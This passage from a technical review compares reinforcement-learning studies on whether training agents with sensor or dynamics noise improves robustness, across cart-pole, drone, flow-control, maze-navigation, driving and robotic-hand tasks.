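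Bordne and Biedenkapp also report that the advantage of resets over ordinary SAC grew with observation noise when they combined the three tasks. For each task and noise level, they rescaled the scores so that a random agent gets 0 and the best method gets 1. A lead of 100 points therefore counts as 0.125 when the best method is 800 points above random, but as 0.5 when noise reduces that range to 200 points. They chose this scale because a given lead matters more when less is achievable, but the rescaled advantage can grow even if the lead in raw points does not.

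The study makes it plausible, but does not prove, that noise also prevented learning on the cart-pole. SAC learns repeatedly from stored experience, while PPO discards its data after each round of updates, so early errors may affect the two differently. The study also measured how well agents learn under noise, not how they perform if the sensor changes after training.

### Memory, training noise or both

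PPO can sometimes learn to balance a pole under observation noise. *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions* (Rodić, 2025), a Delft bachelor's thesis, compared ordinary PPO with three variants on a cart-pole task and a simulated motorway: one with recurrent memory, one with training noise, and one with both. Rodić trained each variant with five seeds for 100,000 steps, then tested every agent for 100 episodes at each of six noise levels from 0 to 0.5. The thesis gives the training noise as σ = 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another.

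As the noise rose, ordinary PPO's score fell from nearly 500 points to about 160 on the cart-pole, and from about 30 to 10 on the motorway. PPO trained with noise still scored more than 18 points on the motorway at the highest noise level. Also adding memory made little difference there.

This cart-pole differs from the one on which the noise-trained agents of Glossop and colleagues failed. Here the agent chooses between two actions, left and right, and gets one point for every step the pole stays up. In the other version, the agent chooses a continuous force, and the reward shrinks exponentially as the cart and pole move away from the target, so an agent that performs poorly may get too little reward to learn from. That could explain the different outcomes, as could the strength of the noise, but nobody has compared the two versions directly.

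Memory alone had a high price. The following table shows the average return of PPO with memory minus that of ordinary PPO on the cart-pole, with both trained on clean readings:

| Test noise σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in return | −229 | −248 | −259 | −63 | +121 | +132 |

In theory, memory should help because an agent can average several readings. The 229-point loss on a clean sensor must be learning loss, since these agents also trained on a clean sensor. A memory of only ten units and a short training run may both have contributed to this loss.

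Rodić measures robustness by dividing the area under the return curve by the clean score, which is a form of the fraction retained. The agent with memory ranked first on the cart-pole by this measure, even though its return averaged 91 points less than ordinary PPO's over the six noise levels. In the thesis's conclusion, however, Rodić ranks the noise-trained agent first. The reported significance tests compare only the agent with memory and ordinary PPO, so the evidence for training with noise comes from the return curves.

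Rodić chose the training noise by training three agents at each of six levels and testing them on a clean sensor. The 0.1 level scored best. As with the drone, a little noise seemed to improve even the clean score, but this is weak evidence because each average covers only three agents and the best of six such averages is partly luck.

### When there is little to gain

Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020) trained larger batches of agents to reduce the drag on a cylinder in a simulated flow (*Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*). Vortices break away from alternate sides of the cylinder and increase its drag. Each agent reads pressure sensors in the wake and controls two small jets, one at the top of the cylinder and one at the bottom.

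Paris and colleagues trained 20 agents at each noise level and reported both the mean and the best score of each batch. The training noise ranged from 0 to 0.1 and the test noise from 0 to 1, as a fraction of the average pressure. The training noise made little difference, and agents trained without noise were, if anything, slightly more robust. These are the results for a clean-trained agent:

| Test noise | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
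|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in drag | 18.4% | 18.1% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 13.1% |

At a noise level of 0.1, the random errors are more than five times as large as the pressure changes the agent needs to detect, yet it loses only 0.6 percentage points. If 18.4 per cent is about the best any agent can do, training at 0.1 could improve performance at that noise level by at most 0.6 points.

Paris and colleagues attribute this tolerance to feedback. The errors are new at every step, so the agent can correct a wrong action with the next one. It acts about 22 times per vortex cycle, which leaves time for errors in the jets to cancel before the flow responds fully.

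The result does not show what would happen under much stronger training noise. The strongest training noise was 0.1, so the table has no specialist for its hardest columns. A specialist might have more to gain there, since the agent loses 5.3 points at a test noise of 1.

### More successes and more crashes

An agent can succeed more often but also fail in different ways, which the success rate alone does not show. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal in a 10 by 10 metre maze. The robot had accurate readings of the goal's distance and direction, and a lidar, a laser sensor that measures the distance to obstacles. Strong Gaussian noise affected the lidar only inside a square zone, which appeared at a random place in each episode. The size of this zone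 varied between conditions, while the strength of the noise stayed the same.

| Algorithm | Training condition | Test without noise | Test with a 7-metre zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | no noise | 83.0% | 35.2% |
| PPO | 3-metre zone | 68.0% | 54.0% |
| TD3 | no noise | 87.2% | 51.4% |
| TD3 | 3-metre zone | 69.6% | below 51.4% |

Training PPO with a noisy zone raised its success rate by 19 points in the largest zone but lowered it by 15 points without noise. Training TD3 this way lowered its success rate in every test. Wisniewski and colleagues repeated each test five times with the same trained agents, so the difference between PPO and TD3 could partly be due to the training seeds.

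In 100 plotted runs through mazes with a 7-metre zone, the clean-trained PPO agent reached the goal 26 times, crashed 24 times and ran out of time in the other 50, often because it stopped when its readings became unreliable. The PPO agent trained with a 3-metre zone had learned to keep driving when it could not tell where the walls were, and in its 100 runs it reached the goal 49 times and crashed 51 times.

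The reward encouraged this. An agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for crashing. It also loses a fiftieth of a point per step, so waiting until the 50-step limit loses 1 point as well. Leaving out the step penalties in episodes that ended before the limit, the clean-trained agent totals 26 − 24 − 50 = −48 points and the noise-trained agent totals 49 − 51 = −2.

Suppose instead that a crash costs c points. The two totals are then equal when

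26 − 24c − 50 = 49 − 51c

which gives c ≈ 2.7. An owner who considers a crash more than 2.7 times as bad as a robot that stops and waits should prefer the clean-trained agent. Retraining with a larger penalty for crashes might produce a robot that copes with noise more cautiously, but this study did not try it.

Wisniewski and colleagues ran similar tests with a camera that went black inside the zone. Most agents trained with 3-metre blackouts did better in blackouts and worse with a working camera. DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, improved from 73.2 to 80.6 per cent in 3-metre zones but dropped from 90.8 to 86.4 per cent without a blackout. Too much disturbance in training ruined performance on a clean sensor, as it had for the drone trained at 1.0. PPO agents trained with 5-metre or 7-metre blackouts failed to reach the goal even with a working camera and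 no obstacles.

### Robust agents without a clean-trained rival

Some noise-trained agents tolerate far more noise than they experienced in training. Duan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data*, trained a simulated car to drive on a two-lane motorway. One network chose between staying in lane and changing lanes, and others controlled the steering and acceleration. During training, most readings had random errors, of up to 5 centimetres in the distance to lane markings and up to 1 metre in the distance to other cars.

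Duan and colleagues then multiplied all the errors by the same factor and tested ten trained policies. Performance changed little up to a factor of seven, with errors of up to 35 centimetres and 7 metres. But they trained no agents without noise, so the car's tolerance may come from the training noise, or the task may not need precise readings, as in the flow-control study.

Pei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand*, trained a robotic hand to fit together two parts it is already holding, such as a syringe and its plunger. The agent has a recurrent memory and receives a camera's estimates of where the parts are, along with the angles of the hand's 22 joints. In training, the position estimates had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre along each axis.

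In simulated tests on two tasks, performance stayed above 60 per cent even when the noise rose to 3 centimetres. Pei and colleagues also added a constant offset to the random noise, the kind of error a badly calibrated camera might produce. With large offsets, the agent did worse on the syringe task than an agent that used only joint angles and no camera.

The agent without a camera is a baseline, like the oscillators in the walking tasks. If an agent with a camera does worse than this baseline, the way it uses the camera is hurting its performance. Training with zero-mean noise taught the hand to cope with estimates scattered around the true value, but not to ignore a camera that was consistently wrong. The hand may also have tolerated random noise partly because its joint angles remained accurate and carry information about the parts in its grip.

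### Noise in the dynamics

A clean-trained agent can beat the specialist even when both have plenty of data. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, showed this with versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout, but their noise changed what happens in the game, not what the agent sees. They altered the probability p of each transition to

p′ = (N·p + δ) ÷ (N + Σδ)

where N is the number of states, δ is a random number drawn for each transition, and the sum keeps the total probability at 1. The change makes some impossible events possible, such as a ghost jumping to a square it could not normally reach.

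The experiments compared agents trained on each altered game with agents trained on the original. Most agents used simple tables of values instead of neural networks, and the results are averages over 500 agents after 1,000 training episodes. In several variants of all three games, agents trained on the original scored higher on the altered game than agents trained on the altered game itself. This also happened with more natural changes, such as ghosts that teleport.

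Bono and colleagues then compared the combinations of state and action that each kind of agent had tried. The agents trained on the original game tended to do at least as well as the specialists when both had explored mostly the same combinations. As the overlap shrank, the specialists tended to do better, presumably because the original game had not prepared the other agents for some of the situations they met.

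Separating mismatch from learning loss makes this less surprising. Occasional random jumps may hardly change the best move in a given position, so the mismatch is small, and the original game is easier to learn from. With a noisy sensor, the agent no longer sees the true position, so the best policy may have to change, as the best lead does in the tiger problem. The finding shows that a specialist can lose, but not how often this happens with noisy sensors.

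Results are mixed for language-model agents, whose noise also does not come from a physical sensor. *NoisyAgent* (2026) found that training in noisy environments also improved agents in clean ones. But in the example described earlier from *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, learning under noise hurt performance even in tests with that same noise.

### When training noise is worth adding

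Training with noise helped when agents trained on clean sensors did much worse under noise and the noise was mild enough for agents to learn. This was true of the drone trained at a noise level of 0.1, PPO on the motorway and PPO in the largest lidar zones. The evidence that training with noise also improves performance on clean sensors is weaker. It comes from one drone and a small tuning experiment, and the lidar agents trained with noise lost 15 to 18 points when tested without it.

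Training with noisy sensors made no difference in the flow-control task, where clean-trained agents already tolerated the noise. A tester can check for this before training any agents with noise by running a clean-trained agent at the expected noise level. If its score hardly falls, there is little to gain from training with noise.

Training noise harmed agents when it stopped them from learning, as in Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole task, or when they came to depend on it, as the drone trained at a noise level of 1.0 seems to have done. No general threshold separates helpful from harmful levels. Noise equal to the target's radius helped the drone and noise ten times as large harmed it, but the limit may differ for other tasks or algorithms. PPO and TD3, for example, reacted differently to the same noisy zones.

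Testing a noise-trained agent and a clean-trained agent at the noise level used to train the first can show whether learning failed. If the clean-trained agent scores higher, the noise-trained agent's learning loss is at least the difference between their scores. Longer training, resets or milder noise are then worth trying before concluding that training with noise doesn't work for the task.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. Agents trained with zero-mean noise still failed under large constant offsets on both the drone and the robotic hand. If a sensor is likely to drift out of calibration, the training should include offsets that stay fixed for a whole episode, and the tests should include offsets larger than those in training.
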